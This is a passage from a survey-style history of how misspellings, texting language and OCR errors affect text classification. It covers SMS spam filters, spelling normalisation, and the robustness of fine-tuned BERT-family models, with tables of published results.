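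To check the quality of the labels, the group asked two experts in quality analysis to categorise 200 comments from one of the businesses, then do the same 200 again a week later. A comment could have more than one label. The group then applied a test that factories use to check measuring instruments, which separates differences between two people from differences between one person's first and second attempts. The two experts' labels did not match 53 percent of the time, and the same expert's labels did not match across the two attempts 35 percent of the time.

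Disagreement between experts can make a classifier look much less accurate than it is. Suppose that every comment has one right category, that each expert finds it with probability a, and that the two seldom make the same mistake. They then agree with probability of about a², so if they agree on 47 percent of comments, a is about 0.69. A perfect classifier would match one expert's labels only 69 percent of the time, and the other 31 percent of its answers would be counted as errors. By comparison, misspelling 40 percent of the words lowered the Reuters SVMs' scores by one to three points.

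The true ceiling was probably higher than 69 percent. Experts could give more than one label, and two sets that differed in a single label counted as a mismatch, which Agarwal and colleagues accept lowered the agreement. They also note that practitioners regard about 30 percent disagreement between expert labellers as normal. On the same assumptions, 70 percent agreement would put the ceiling at 84 percent. Even then, the gap between the ceiling and 100 percent would be much larger than the loss from moderate misspelling on Reuters.

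Two members of the group, Godbole and Roy, later built a system for analysing customer satisfaction, which they describe in *Text classification, business intelligence, and interactivity* (2008). It combined a classifier with an interactive screen for labelling text, and several contact-centre clients used it.

### How far the result reaches

The group concluded that text noise has a limited effect on classification, that good feature selection and a robust classifier can deal with it, and that companies should take the most care over categories and labels. Their feedback data strongly supports the advice on labels. The claim about text noise is sound for the case they tested, which was long documents on broad topics, with plenty of training examples and random errors. Sperduti and Moreo (2026), in *Misspellings in natural language processing*, a survey of later work, likewise say the paper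 partly dismissed the problem for topic classification of edited text.

The formula 1 − p^k holds only if a writer's errors are independent from one copy of a word to the next. Many people instead misspell a word the same way every time, as someone who believes that "received" is spelt "recieved" will. The chance that a classifier trained on edited text gets the correct spelling is then 1 − p, however long the document is. At p = 0.7 that chance is 30 percent, compared with 83 percent for a word that appears five times with independent errors.

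However, a regular misspelling does no harm if the training text contains it too. Agarwal and colleagues note that noise in their contact-centre data tends to be uniform in this way. But they trained those classifiers on text from the same source as the test text, so they tested human errors only in this favourable case. They did not test a classifier trained on edited text on call notes or customer emails, though any company with clean documents and no labelled notes would be in that position.

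*Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies* (2018) notes that the group also did not report Reuters results for training on noisy text and testing on clean text. An archive would face this case if it had labelled its old scans and then wanted to classify new documents that were never scanned.

The group say their result also depends on having a large corpus, because in a small one even a little noise would make the training and test texts noticeably different. They did not test this directly, but the 90-topic figures are consistent with it. A later paper, *The effect of noise in automatic text classification* (2011), applied simulated noise to 20 Newsgroups and to TechTC-300, a set of 300 smaller classification problems built from a web directory. One would expect noise to do more harm in these smaller problems.

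The documents were also fairly long. In the 90-topic training set, the average story has between 93 and 1,263 words depending on the topic, according to Thoma, in *The Reuters Dataset*. Agarwal and colleagues list text messages among the kinds of noisy writing that prompted their study, and say that people's urge to type less has given text messages their own language, but they discuss no accuracy figures for them. A single text message holds at most 160 characters, or about 30 words, so a word that indicates its category will usually occur only once.

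The invented wheat classifier needs two of its three words, "wheat", "grain" and "tonnes". With 40 percent of words misspelt at random, a story that contains each word three times still has a correct copy of at least two of them 99 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a message that contains each word once.

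## 2006–2016: text messages, chat and social media

Text messages are too short to repeat key words the way a newswire story does, so a misspelling is more likely to cause a classification error. But their odd spellings are mostly deliberate and habitual, so a classifier trained on messages can learn "u", "gr8" or "sooo" like any other word.

### Texting language

Researchers call these spelling habits texting language. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee et al., 2026) cites two measurements of how common they are. Lyddy and colleagues (2014) found that about a quarter of the words in real text messages departed from standard spelling. Baldwin and colleagues (2013) found that about a quarter of the words on Twitter were missing from their word list, compared with 17 percent in edited English. The difference is only about eight points because edited English also contains many names and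 technical terms that word lists lack.

Much of this spelling follows patterns. In *Investigation and modeling of the structure of texting language*, Choudhury, Saraf and colleagues (2007) described these patterns with a hidden Markov model and estimated its probabilities from hand-annotated messages. In this type of model, the typed text is the visible result of hidden steps through the letters of the standard word. At each step, the writer types the letter, changes it or skips it.

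A simplified version of such a model, with invented figures, might assume that writers skip a vowel 40 percent of the time and a consonant 5 percent of the time, and otherwise type the right letter. The probability of typing "tomorrow" as "tmrw", which skips all three vowels and one of the two r's, is then about 0.5 percent. Typing it as "omoo", which skips t, w and both r's, is about 4,000 times less likely. Counting edits would not separate the two, because each is four deletions away from "tomorrow". Four edits is also too many for a spelling checker that looks for words one edit away. A fuller model would add spelling by sound, as in "2" for "to".

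Even when informal spelling follows regular patterns, writers can spell the same word in several ways, such as "tonight", "tonite", "2night" and "2nite". If the word occurs in 8 of 80 spam messages and the four spellings are equally common, each appears in two messages. A system that deletes words found in fewer than three training messages would remove all four.

### Spam filters built for email

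Spam gave researchers a practical reason to classify text messages. Gómez Hidalgo, Cajigas Bringas and colleagues (2006), in *Content based SMS spam filtering*, built one collection of messages in English and one in Spanish to test whether the Bayesian filters used against email spam would also work on text messages. They concluded that the techniques transferred well. According to Waheeb and Ghazali (2017), in *Content-based SMS Classification*, the group compared naive Bayes, an SVM and two methods that learn rules or decision trees, using information gain to choose the words. The SVM did best in both languages, with 200 features for English and every feature with positive information gain for Spanish.

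A year later, Cormack, Gómez Hidalgo and Puertas Sánz, in *Feature Engineering for Mobile (SMS) Spam Filtering*, used variations of these collections to find out which features a filter needs. Their English set had 1,002 legitimate messages and 82 spam messages. The Spanish set had 1,157 legitimate messages from a joke contest and 199 spam messages reported by phone users. Jokes probably resemble spam less than ordinary messages between friends and shops do, so the Spanish test may be too easy.

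Cormack and colleagues tested two email filters, Bogofilter and OSBF-Lua, that had done well in TREC, a series of public evaluations of search and filtering software. Each filter processed the messages first in their original form and then in a converted form. To convert a message, they listed its words, its lower-cased words, its character 2-grams and 3-grams, and pairs of nearby words, then gave the filter a made-up word for each item on the list. Any difference between a filter's two runs therefore came from the features.

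The score in the table is the probability that a filter rates a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random spam message, so lower is better.

| Filter | Input | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogofilter | original messages | 1.31% | 1.28% |
| Bogofilter | converted messages | 0.12% | 0.19% |
| OSBF-Lua | original messages | 5.72% | 2.21% |
| OSBF-Lua | converted messages | 0.24% | 0.27% |
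| SVM | same features | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Logistic regression | same features | 0.17% | 0.13% |
| Compression model (DMC) | original messages | 0.14% | 0.17% |

The English set contains 82,164 possible pairs of one spam and one legitimate message. Bogofilter put about 1,075 of these pairs in the wrong order on the original messages and about 95 on the converted ones. This improvement is statistically significant, since the confidence intervals for the two scores do not overlap. The differences among the five methods with good scores are not significant, because the set has only 82 spam messages.

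### Why word pairs and n-grams helped

In a bag-of-words model, a message of fifteen four-letter words has at most fifteen features, most of which occur once. Pairing each word with each of the five before it adds 60 features, and character 2-grams and 3-grams add another 75. These features all come from the same fifteen words, so having ten times as many does not provide ten times as much evidence. Some of the added features are still better evidence than single words. For example, "call" and "free" both appear in messages between friends, but they seldom appear close together except in advertisements.

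Character n-grams connect spellings that a bag of words treats as unrelated, as they did for misread words in Cavnar and Trenkle's 1994 method. For example, one spam message in a later collection ends with "txtStop" because the sender left out a space. A word-based filter can't use "txtStop" if it wasn't in the training data. A filter based on 3-grams splits it, in lower case, into "txt", "xts", "tst", "sto" and "top", and already has weights for "txt", "sto" and "top" if "txt" and "stop" appeared in other spam it was trained on.

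Compression models get a similar benefit without a list of features. A compression model learns to predict the next part of a text from what came before, and better predictions let it store the text in fewer bits. The filter trains one model on spam and another on legitimate messages, then assigns a new message to the class whose model stores it in fewer bits. Because the models work below the level of words, a spelling doesn't need to be in a vocabulary.

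The same three researchers extended the test to blog comments and email summaries in *Spam filtering for short messages* (2007). Using different features again improved bag-of-words filters substantially, while compression models performed well without modification. The researchers called content filtering for short messages "surprisingly effective".

### The public collection

Small test sets made these results hard to build on. In 2011 Almeida, Gómez Hidalgo and Yamakami released a much larger set of 4,827 legitimate and 747 spam messages in *Contributions to the study of SMS spam filtering*. An SVM did best of the many classifiers they tried. The top accuracy was 97.64 percent, according to Waheeb and Ghazali. A program that let every message through would have scored 86.6 percent. Almeida and colleagues did not delete function words or reduce words to stems, as topic classifiers routinely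 do, because both steps tend to hurt spam filters.

UCI Machine Learning Repository's *SMS Spam Collection* (2012) gives the collection's size as 467 kilobytes, or about 80 characters and some fifteen words a message. Even in messages this short, spam can withstand a good deal of misspelling because it contains many telling words. One sample message has "URGENT", "awarded", "Bonus", "Prize" and "Call", as well as several phone numbers. Counting the phone numbers as one item, the message has six telling items, and at least two of them survive 96 percent of the time when 40 percent of words are wrong. In the invented wheat example, which had three telling words, at least two survived the same noise only 65 percent of the time. Spam repeats its evidence in different words, whereas a long news story repeats the same word.

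This density also means a filter needs little training. Waheeb and Ghazali describe a naive Bayes filter for phones that started from ten spam and ten legitimate messages. It sorted the remaining 855 messages with 90 percent accuracy, learning from the user's corrections as it went. About half of those messages were spam, so guessing would have been about 50 percent accurate.

Tan, Goharian and Sherr (2012), in *$100,000 Prize Jackpot. Call Now! Identifying the Pertinent Features of SMS Spam*, ran one SVM on the public collection with many different feature sets:

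| Features | F1 |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.6% |
| Cormack and colleagues' features | 96.6% |
| Character 3-grams only | 96.0% |
| Character n-grams of one to five characters | 96.8% |

The character n-grams scored as well as the elaborate feature set without using word pairs, and halved the gap between the bag of words and a perfect score. The 3-grams alone scored nearly as well and took 9 seconds to compute and classify, compared with 24 for the features of Cormack and colleagues. Discarding punctuation and symbols made those features slightly less accurate, so the irregular punctuation of text messages is also somewhat useful for classification.

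The presence of a number was the strongest single sign of spam. Tan and colleagues had replaced every number with the same placeholder because some of the collection's sources had already masked theirs with symbols. This was also a form of normalisation, though not of spelling. It combined hundreds of different strings into one feature.

### Slang as a sign of where a message came from

Tan and colleagues also found that some Singaporean slang words occurred only in legitimate messages. At least 3,375 of the 4,827 legitimate messages came from a corpus at the National University of Singapore, whose contributors were mostly students there, while 425 of the spam messages came from a British complaints website. One legitimate message reads "Ok lar... Joking wif u oni...". A classifier that gives "lar" and "wif" large weights has learned to recognise the writing of Singaporean students, which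 helps on this collection but would help far less on messages from British users.

Tan and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by changing pound signs to dollar signs and "uk" to "sg", but they left the slang in place. Waheeb and Ghazali removed 142 messages that contained Singaporean particles such as "lor" and "lah". They had also merged three public collections and found that these shared many sources. Of 7,802 messages, 1,751 were duplicates and another 299 matched an existing message except for digits or currency symbols. If copies of a message are in both the training and test sets, a filter can score well by recognising a message it has already seen.

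Tolerance of odd spelling therefore explains only part of the high scores on text-message spam. The vocabulary of spam also contributes, and the way people assembled the data may too.

### Chat by topic

Topic is harder to recognise than spam in this kind of text, because a line of chat may contain no topical words. "Joking wif u oni", for example, could come from a conversation about anything. It makes sense to join the lines of a conversation into one document before classifying it, which restores some of the repetition that single lines lack.

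Suppose, with invented figures, that one line in twenty contains a word that gives the topic away. A classifier that takes lines one at a time finds such a word in 5 percent of them, while one that takes whole conversations of 40 lines finds at least one in 87 percent. If people misspell a quarter of these words beyond recognition, the figures fall to 3.75 percent for single lines and 78 percent for conversations. In this example, the choice between lines and conversations matters far more than the spelling does. However, joining lines can mix topics, because people change the subject and a chat room may have several conversations at once.

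### Rewriting messages in standard spelling

Developers can normalise the text first instead of training a classifier on informal spelling. The classifier then receives "tonight" however the writer typed it. The simplest normaliser is a dictionary that maps "u" to "you" and "gr8" to "great". It is fast and easy to correct, but it misses any spelling that is not listed. It also replaces a spelling with the same word in every message, even though "wk", for example, can mean "week" or "work".

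Noisy-channel decoding picks by probability. The idea goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, in which noise garbles a signal on its way from sender to receiver. The normaliser treats the standard word as the signal and the typed form as its garbled version. It looks for the standard word w that makes this product largest:

P(w | previous word) · P(typed form | w)

The first factor is a language model, which developers can estimate by counting word pairs in ordinary text. The second, the channel model, gives the probability that someone who means w types this form. A hidden Markov model like the one for "tmrw" can provide this probability.

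Here is how the decoder handles "wk", again with invented probabilities:

| Typed text | Candidate | P(candidate given previous word) | P("wk" given candidate) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next wk | week | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| next wk | work | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.000015 |
| at wk | week | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.00001 |
| at wk | work | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.0006 |

The decoder writes "next week" and "at work", where a dictionary would get one of the two wrong. When several neighbouring words are doubtful, it multiplies the products along the message and searches for the best overall sequence.

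Vinciarelli's handwriting recogniser chose words in much the same way as a noisy-channel normaliser, but from ink instead of typed letters. Both can output only words on their lists. Unless developers let the normaliser leave unknown words unchanged, it may turn "lor" into "for" or "lord", and the classifier then receives a wrong word instead of an unusual but informative one.

### What normalisation did for classification

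Taggers and parsers have the clearest need for standard text because they have to analyse every word. Baldwin and colleagues, whom Ryu and colleagues cite, found that a parser could handle much social media text only after they relaxed its rules on punctuation and capitals.

Almeida, Silva and colleagues (2016) applied normalisation to spam in text messages and instant messaging in *Text normalization and semantic indexing to enhance Instant Messaging and SMS spam filtering*. Silva explains the same approach in a thesis, *Normalização textual e indexação semântica aplicadas da filtragem de SMS spam*. Text messages are short and full of slang, symbols and acronyms, which make it hard even to tell where one word ends and the next begins. The method uses dictionaries to rewrite such terms. It then adds new terms from semantic dictionaries, which record how the meanings of words are related,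 and uses the context to detect which meaning applies. Silva tested this on real messages with several established classifiers and concluded that it can improve spam filtering.

The conclusion applies to rewriting and expansion together, so an improvement is weak evidence that non-standard spelling had been the problem. Expansion might add "prize" as a feature to a message that contains "win", which helps a classifier with only fifteen words to work on even if the sender spelled every word correctly.

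Normalisation can also remove useful evidence. Waheeb and Ghazali replaced words that mix letters and digits, such as "2morrow", with a single placeholder so that the classifier did not have to learn each spelling separately. But a pattern that catches "2morrow", which suggests a legitimate message, would presumably also catch "BOX95QU", which suggests spam because it is part of a postal address in one of the spam samples. The placeholder for numbers worked because nearly every kind of number is a sign of spam.

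Spelling normalisation should help most when a developer has trained a classifier on edited text and has no labelled messages from which it could learn spellings like "tonite".

### The dispute over normalisation

Many developers regarded normalisation as cleaning, like removing OCR errors. The computational linguist Jacob Eisenstein objected in 2013 that non-standard spelling carries social meaning. A writer who types "workin" conveys something about the occasion, and perhaps about who they are, and changing the word to "working" removes that information.

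Al Sharou and colleagues proposed in 2021 to test by experiment whether non-standard content is harmful or useful noise. They count it as harmful if a model does better without it, and useful if the model does worse. In *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, Borenstein (2024) objects that this test ignores the writers, because standardising African American Vernacular English or the language of historical documents can erase part of a culture, regardless of the effect on a model's score.

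The test also has a technical weakness, because its result depends on the data. On the public SMS collection, "wif" would probably count as useful noise, since removing it takes away a sign that a message is legitimate. The same spelling could be worthless or misleading in messages from another country.

Keeping non-standard spelling also carries a risk. Ryu and colleagues cite research from 2020 in which classifiers flagged African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other text. A moderation system that uses dialect as evidence of abuse is unfair to people who use that dialect. Normalising the text might reduce this bias, but only by removing the dialect, which Borenstein warns against. Better training labels would address the bias without changing what people wrote.

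The dispute matters little in practice for topic classifiers. "2nite" and "tonight" are equally informative about whether a message concerns football, so merging them loses nothing. The dispute does matter when classifying texts by the writer's age, formality or authorship, because the spelling itself is evidence.

Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, measured what readers infer from non-standard spelling. They wrote 70 pairs of short tweets that differed in the spelling of one word, such as "See you tomorrow" and "See you 2morrow". They showed each pair side by side, with the differing word marked, to participants drawn from 217 people born in the UK. Participants rated how formal each tweet was and how careful its writer was, on scales from 0 to 100, and guessed the writer's age. On average, non-standard spelling lowered the formality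 rating from 66 to 22, the carefulness rating from 75 to 33, and the guessed age from 33 to 22.

Nguyen and Rosseel then put the same tasks to twelve language models. The table gives the average fall in rating, in points, for people and for OpenAI's GPT-5:

| Change in spelling | Formality, people | Carefulness, people | Formality, GPT-5 | Carefulness, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for sound ("l8") | 56 | 34 | 49 | 62 |
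| Dropped vowels ("wknd") | 49 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
| Dropped g ("workin") | 47 | 41 | 42 | 53 |
| Lengthened sound ("baaaad") | 47 | 32 | 38 | 55 |
| Lengthened in writing only ("funnnn") | 45 | 37 | 40 | 60 |
| Neighbouring key ("shpuld") | 36 | 57 | 31 | 73 |
| Swapped letters ("certianly") | 30 | 50 | 33 | 72 |

People judged deliberate spellings such as "l8" mainly informal and typing errors such as "certianly" mainly careless. A normaliser that corrects both therefore removes a choice of tone along with the mistake. GPT-5 also rated typing errors as the most careless spellings, but it rated deliberate spellings as very careless too, and "l8" as more careless than informal.

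GPT-5's average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's, where 1 means the same order, but a simple program that gave standard spellings about 100 points and all others about 0 reached 0.72. Comparing the size of the drop within each pair is a stricter test, because a model must estimate how much a particular spelling matters. On that measure, GPT-5 scored 0.52 and the simple program about zero.

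Most of the models gave the standard form of every variant when Nguyen and Rosseel asked for it, so they could have been used to normalise the words on this list. They did much worse at judging tweets one at a time, where GPT-5's correlation for the size of the drop fell from 0.52 to 0.17. A classifier that handles incoming messages also has to judge them this way, because it gets only the version that the writer typed.

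## From 2018: fine-tuned language models on misspelt and scanned text

The classifiers in the studies so far learned almost entirely from labelled examples. In 2018 Google researchers released BERT, a language model already trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. To sort complaints or reviews, a developer adds a small classification layer to such a model and continues training it on labelled texts, a step called fine-tuning. BERT beat the best earlier results on many language tasks, and companies soon began to fine-tune it on chats, emails and OCR text. But BERT had learned mostly from edited text, and misspelt words affect it and bag-of-words classifiers differently.

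### How a wrong letter reaches the classifier

BERT reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments. Its tokeniser, WordPiece, finds the longest token that matches the start of a word, then repeats this on what is left until it reaches the end. "Communicates" is not in the vocabulary, so WordPiece splits it into "communicate" and "##s", where "##" marks a fragment that continues a word. This split does little harm because the two pieces together mean roughly the same as the whole word.

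A typing error can produce pieces that have nothing to do with the word. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, took up the problem because they were building a WhatsApp system to screen job applicants, who made many typing errors on their phones. They printed WordPiece's output for a sentence from a film review before and after replacing 5 percent of its characters with neighbouring keys:

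| Correct word | Tokens | Misspelt word | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| its | its | 8ts | 8, ##ts |
| and | and | abd | abd |
| rather | rather | rathee | rat, ##hee |
| nature | nature | natuee | nat, ##ue, ##e |

The tokeniser splits "natuee" into "nat", "##ue" and "##e" because its vocabulary has no token "natuee", "natue" or "natu". It keeps "Abd" whole because the vocabulary contains it.

A bag-of-words classifier trained on clean reviews would ignore "rathee" and "natuee", whereas BERT processes the pieces "rat" and "nat". In the terms Vinciarelli used for handwriting, most misspellings remove a correct word from BERT's input and add a false one.

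What happens next depends on the rest of the sentence. BERT represents each token as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in its basic version, and passes the vectors through 12 layers. Each layer updates every vector with information from the other tokens. The classification layer then takes one vector h that stands for the whole text and computes

P(category) = softmax(W h)

where W has a row of 768 weights for each category, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

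Misspelling "not" removes one term from a linear SVM's sum and leaves the other terms unchanged. In BERT, the vector for "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it, so the same misspelling also changes the effect of "good". But context can help BERT recover from a misspelling. If BERT splits "human natue" into "human", "nat" and "##ue", the tokens on either side of "nat" influence its vector, so it need not be close to the vector for "nat" as a separate word.

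Misspellings also increase the number of tokens in a text. The twelve-word sentence above has 13 tokens when spelled correctly and 17 with four typing errors. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so the end of a long, noisy document may be cut off.

Kumar and colleagues blamed WordPiece for the losses they measured, and they tested two replacements on the task of rating how similar two sentences are. One kept every word whole, so BERT received a misspelt word as a single token meaning "unknown". The other split words into runs of up to six characters. On clean text, the correlation with the correct ratings was 0.89 with WordPiece, 0.69 with whole words and 0.73 with character runs. With 10 percent of characters replaced, the figures were 0.65, 0.41 and 0.46. The test was not quite fair to the replacements, because BERT had learned its vocabulary with WordPiece. Still, the results give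 no reason to think that splitting words differently would have reduced the losses.

### Typing errors in film reviews

For classification, Kumar and colleagues used two collections of texts that people had labelled positive or negative. IMDB has 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing. SST-2 has short texts taken from film reviews, 67,349 for training and 872 for testing. Kumar and colleagues replaced characters throughout each collection before dividing it into training and test texts, so both contained the same kind of noise.

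Bagla, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Text Data*, a follow-up with two of the same authors and nearly the same title, repeated the test with the same recipe for noise and the same version of BERT. The F1 scores were very different:

| Characters replaced | Reviews, 2020 | Reviews, 2021 | Sentences, 2020 | Sentences, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 93.8% | 89% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 79% | 91.4% | 80% | 88.0% |
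| 10% | 62% | 88.2% | 70% | 84.7% |
| 15% | 51% | 84.3% | 60% | 80.4% |
| 20% | 44% | 81.0% | 54% | 79.0% |

Bagla and colleagues do not comment on the difference, but the later figures are easier to believe. In 2020 the score for reviews fell to 41 percent at the highest noise level, while random guessing would score about 50. A classifier trained on equally noisy text should not do worse than random guessing, so some of the 2020 training runs probably failed. In the 2021 paper, three other language models, RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet, scored between 86.5 and 90.5 percent on the reviews at 10 percent noise, close to that paper's figure for BERT.

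If the 2021 figures are right, BERT's losses were moderate for the amount of damage. Replacing 10 percent of characters damages about 41 percent of five-letter words and 57 percent of eight-letter ones, and BERT lost 5.6 points on the reviews. The SVMs of Agarwal and colleagues lost less with 40 percent of words misspelt, but they classified text by topic rather than opinion. Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Bagla and colleagues ran a bag-of-words classifier on the noisy reviews, so their results can't show whether BERT tolerated the errors better or worse than an older classifier would have.

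RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was trained for longer and on more text, had the best score on the reviews at every noise level. On the sentences, its lead had disappeared by 20 percent noise. Bagla and colleagues do not establish why RoBERTa did better on the reviews. One possible reason is that its training text included many web pages, which contain more misspellings than books and Wikipedia do.

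Bagla and colleagues also ran BERT on tasks other than classification. The scores use different measures, so the last column is only a rough guide:

| Task | Clean text | 10% of characters replaced | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, positive or negative | 93.8 | 88.2 | 6% |
| Sentences, positive or negative | 91.8 | 84.7 | 8% |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 94.5 | 85.0 | 10% |
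| Answering questions about a passage | 71.8 | 55.2 | 23% |
| Rating the similarity of two sentences | 89.6 | 62.4 | 30% |

Classification performance fell least, as in the OCR studies of the early 2000s. Rating similarity requires a model to compare two sentences closely, and typing errors affect each sentence independently, so even sentences that were identical no longer match.

All these errors were random. Sun and colleagues (2020), whose work Kumar and colleagues discuss, put typing errors into the most informative words instead and found that this hurt BERT more than random errors did.

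### Scanned documents

*Is your OCR good enough?* (2021) compares several kinds of classifiers, including deep neural networks, on whole documents from Dutch-language collections. Using OCR text did not in general harm the results and sometimes improved them. The improvements are odd, since errors add no information about a document's category. They may be due to chance, or the errors may have acted as a crude form of feature selection by turning rare words into strings that a classifier ignores.

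In *The influence of optical character recognition quality*, a dissertation on digitised historical texts, Jiang (2022) found that OCR errors interfered less when a model represented a whole document as one vector than when it represented single words. BERT was more sensitive to the errors than older models, such as Word2Vec, when it encoded words and sentences. The older models give each word the same vector wherever it occurs, whereas BERT computes the vector from the surrounding words, so a misread neighbour can change it. Jiang also found that fine-tuned BERT did better on OCR text than BERT without fine-tuning.

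For tasks other than classification, OCR errors were more harmful. In 2020 van Strien, Beelen and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of OCR Quality on Downstream NLP Tasks*, ran widely used tools on 30,509 historical newspaper articles, both as OCR text and as corrected by people. They sorted the articles into four bands by how closely the characters of the two versions agreed, from over 90 percent to 70 percent or less. Then they checked how often a tool gave the same answer on both versions:

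| Task | Best band | Worst band |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names of people (F1) | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Finding names of places (F1) | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Grammatical link between neighbouring words (accuracy) | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Grammatical link between words more than five apart (accuracy) | 0.57 | 0.09 |

The true losses were probably larger, because Van Strien and colleagues could score only the words they matched between the two versions, and the unmatched words were the most badly damaged. They matched 78 percent of words in the best band and 30 percent in the worst.

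Van Strien and colleagues tested topic modelling, in which a program groups documents by shared vocabulary without any labels, but not classifiers. They built one set of 15 topics from the OCR text and another from the corrected text, paired up the most similar topics, and counted the articles whose main topic was the same in both. On average, 42 percent matched in the best band and 20 percent in the worst. This may not contradict the Dutch study, which found topic modelling on OCR text largely unharmed, because the program starts from random values and can produce quite different topics even from the same clean text. Van Strien and colleagues do not say how far two such runs would have agreed. They also found that the topics from OCR text were different but still made sense. The categories of a classifier trained on labels can't change in this way, because people have fixed them in advance.

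Language models trained further on OCR text also diverge from those trained further on corrected text. Van Strien and colleagues trained a Word2Vec model further on OCR text and, separately, on corrected text. The two versions often ranked different words as most similar, especially for the worst scans. With small collections, models like BERT diverge more than Word2Vec does.

### Brand names on photographs

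The text on a shampoo bottle is much harder for OCR software to read than a newspaper article. Vitman and colleagues ran Apple's OCR software on 6,642 photographs of cosmetics from Open Beauty Facts, a public database that volunteers maintain. The classifier had to pick the brand from 73 options. Brands often print their names in ornate lettering, so the software tended to misread the word that identified the brand. "Garnier" became "GARNICR" and "Weleda" became "WVELEDA".

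Vitman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on 5,313 of the OCR texts and tested them on the other 1,329. They also trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), an older design that takes a fixed vector for each word as input.

| Classifier, trained and tested on OCR text | Accuracy | F1, averaged over brands |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 82% | 0.76 |
| BERT | 80% | 0.73 |
| CNN | 76% | 0.69 |

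Only 55 percent of the test texts contained the exact brand name, so all three classifiers recognised many brands from other evidence. Some of it must have come from other words on the label, since a brand tends to use the same product names and slogans across its products. Subword tokens may also have helped. "GARNICR" and "GARNIER" share their first five letters, so their tokens can overlap, and a model that sees the misreading often enough in training can learn it.

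Vitman and colleagues compared these scores with results on text that people had typed, where all three classifiers reached about 0.99. The gap of more than 20 points overstates the effect of OCR errors, because the typed text was the product's name and brand from the database, not a corrected copy of the label. It therefore nearly always revealed the correct class and left out most of the small print.

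They also trained each classifier on one version of the text and tested it on another. The three versions were the OCR text, the typed text, and OCR text in which a program had replaced words resembling a brand name with that name. The CNN's F1 stayed between 0.62 and 0.81, while BERT and RoBERTa scored between 0.35 and 0.70. This suggests that fine-tuned language models depend much more on training text that matches the test text.

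But some of the figures look wrong. With typed text for both training and testing, the version of BERT that keeps capital letters and the one that converts everything to lower case scored 0.99 and 0.27 respectively, although lower-casing a brand name hardly makes it harder to recognise. BERT also lost about half its score when the training and test texts differed only in whether words resembling brand names had been replaced. Some of the training runs may have failed, and the mismatched scores deserve little weight.

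### Typing errors that look human

Fine-tuned models did worst at telling machine-written text from human writing. Kim and Lee (2026) built a Korean test of this in *Beyond Surface Cues*. For the essay part, they took 1,500 essays by school pupils and had five language models write essays on the same topics. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on the pupils' essays and those of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then tested it on essays by all five models.

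On clean essays, XLM-RoBERTa did better than Kim and Lee's own detector. When they added typing errors to the machine-written test essays, XLM-RoBERTa performed close to chance once the error rate passed 3 percent.

Kim and Lee added three kinds of error: swapping a consonant for a similar or neighbouring one, adding or deleting spaces, and confusing pairs of syllables that Korean writers often mix up. They applied each kind in turn at the stated rate, so a text at "3 percent" could have an error rate above 3 percent. Korean writing groups several letters into a block, which computers usually store as a single character. A wrong consonant therefore replaces the whole character, which may disrupt a subword tokeniser more than one wrong letter does in English.

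Their own detector counts 47 features of a text, such as how regular the spacing is and how much the sentence lengths vary. It combines them in five groups, each with its own small classifier. Kim and Lee also tried putting all 47 features into a single classifier. The table gives the probability that a detector rates a random machine-written essay as more machine-like than a random pupil's essay, so 50 percent is guessing:

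| Typing errors | 47 features in five groups | 47 features in one classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2% | 93.1% |
| 1% | 87.3% | 89.3% |
| 3% | 81.0% | 80.0% |
| 5% | 75.5% | 69.1% |
| 10% | 68.8% | 46.5% |

The single classifier, an ordinary linear model with no tokens or language model in it, ended up slightly worse than guessing. The weakness therefore isn't peculiar to models like XLM-RoBERTa and comes at least partly from the task. Pupils make spelling and spacing mistakes and language models seldom do, so a detector learns to associate tidy spelling with machines. A typing error in a machine-written essay hides evidence of the machine and also counts, to the detector, as evidence that a person wrote the essay.

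Kim and Lee conclude that fine-tuned detectors are hard to use in practice because real text is full of typing errors, but their test supports a narrower conclusion. They put errors only into the machine-written essays and left the pupils' essays and all the training text unchanged, which imitates someone trying to pass off a machine's essay as their own. They did not test what happens when typing errors are equally common in both kinds of essay, or when the training text contains them.

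### Why the results point both ways

These studies differ in error rate, training text, length and kind of category, so comparing their headline scores explains little. Experiments that changed only one of these factors are more useful.

Jiang, D'Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating BERT-based Scientific Relation Classifiers for Scholarly Knowledge Graph Construction*, varied the error rate and the training text separately. They fine-tuned SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, to classify how two marked terms in a sentence from a scientific abstract are related, for example whether one is part of the other or is used for it.

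To add noise, they replaced words with misreadings from a dictionary that other researchers had compiled from 178,381 scanned English books of 1700 to 1922. "System" became "syftcm", for instance, presumably because old printers used a long "s" that looks like an "f". In the lighter version about 18 percent of words were wrong, and in the heavier one about 49 percent. The F1 scores on their largest collection were:

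| Training text | Clean test text | 18% of words wrong | 49% of words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.3% | 72.8% | 57.4% |
| 18% of words wrong | 78.6% | 77.4% | 69.3% |
| 49% of words wrong | 77.1% | 74.9% | 70.9% |

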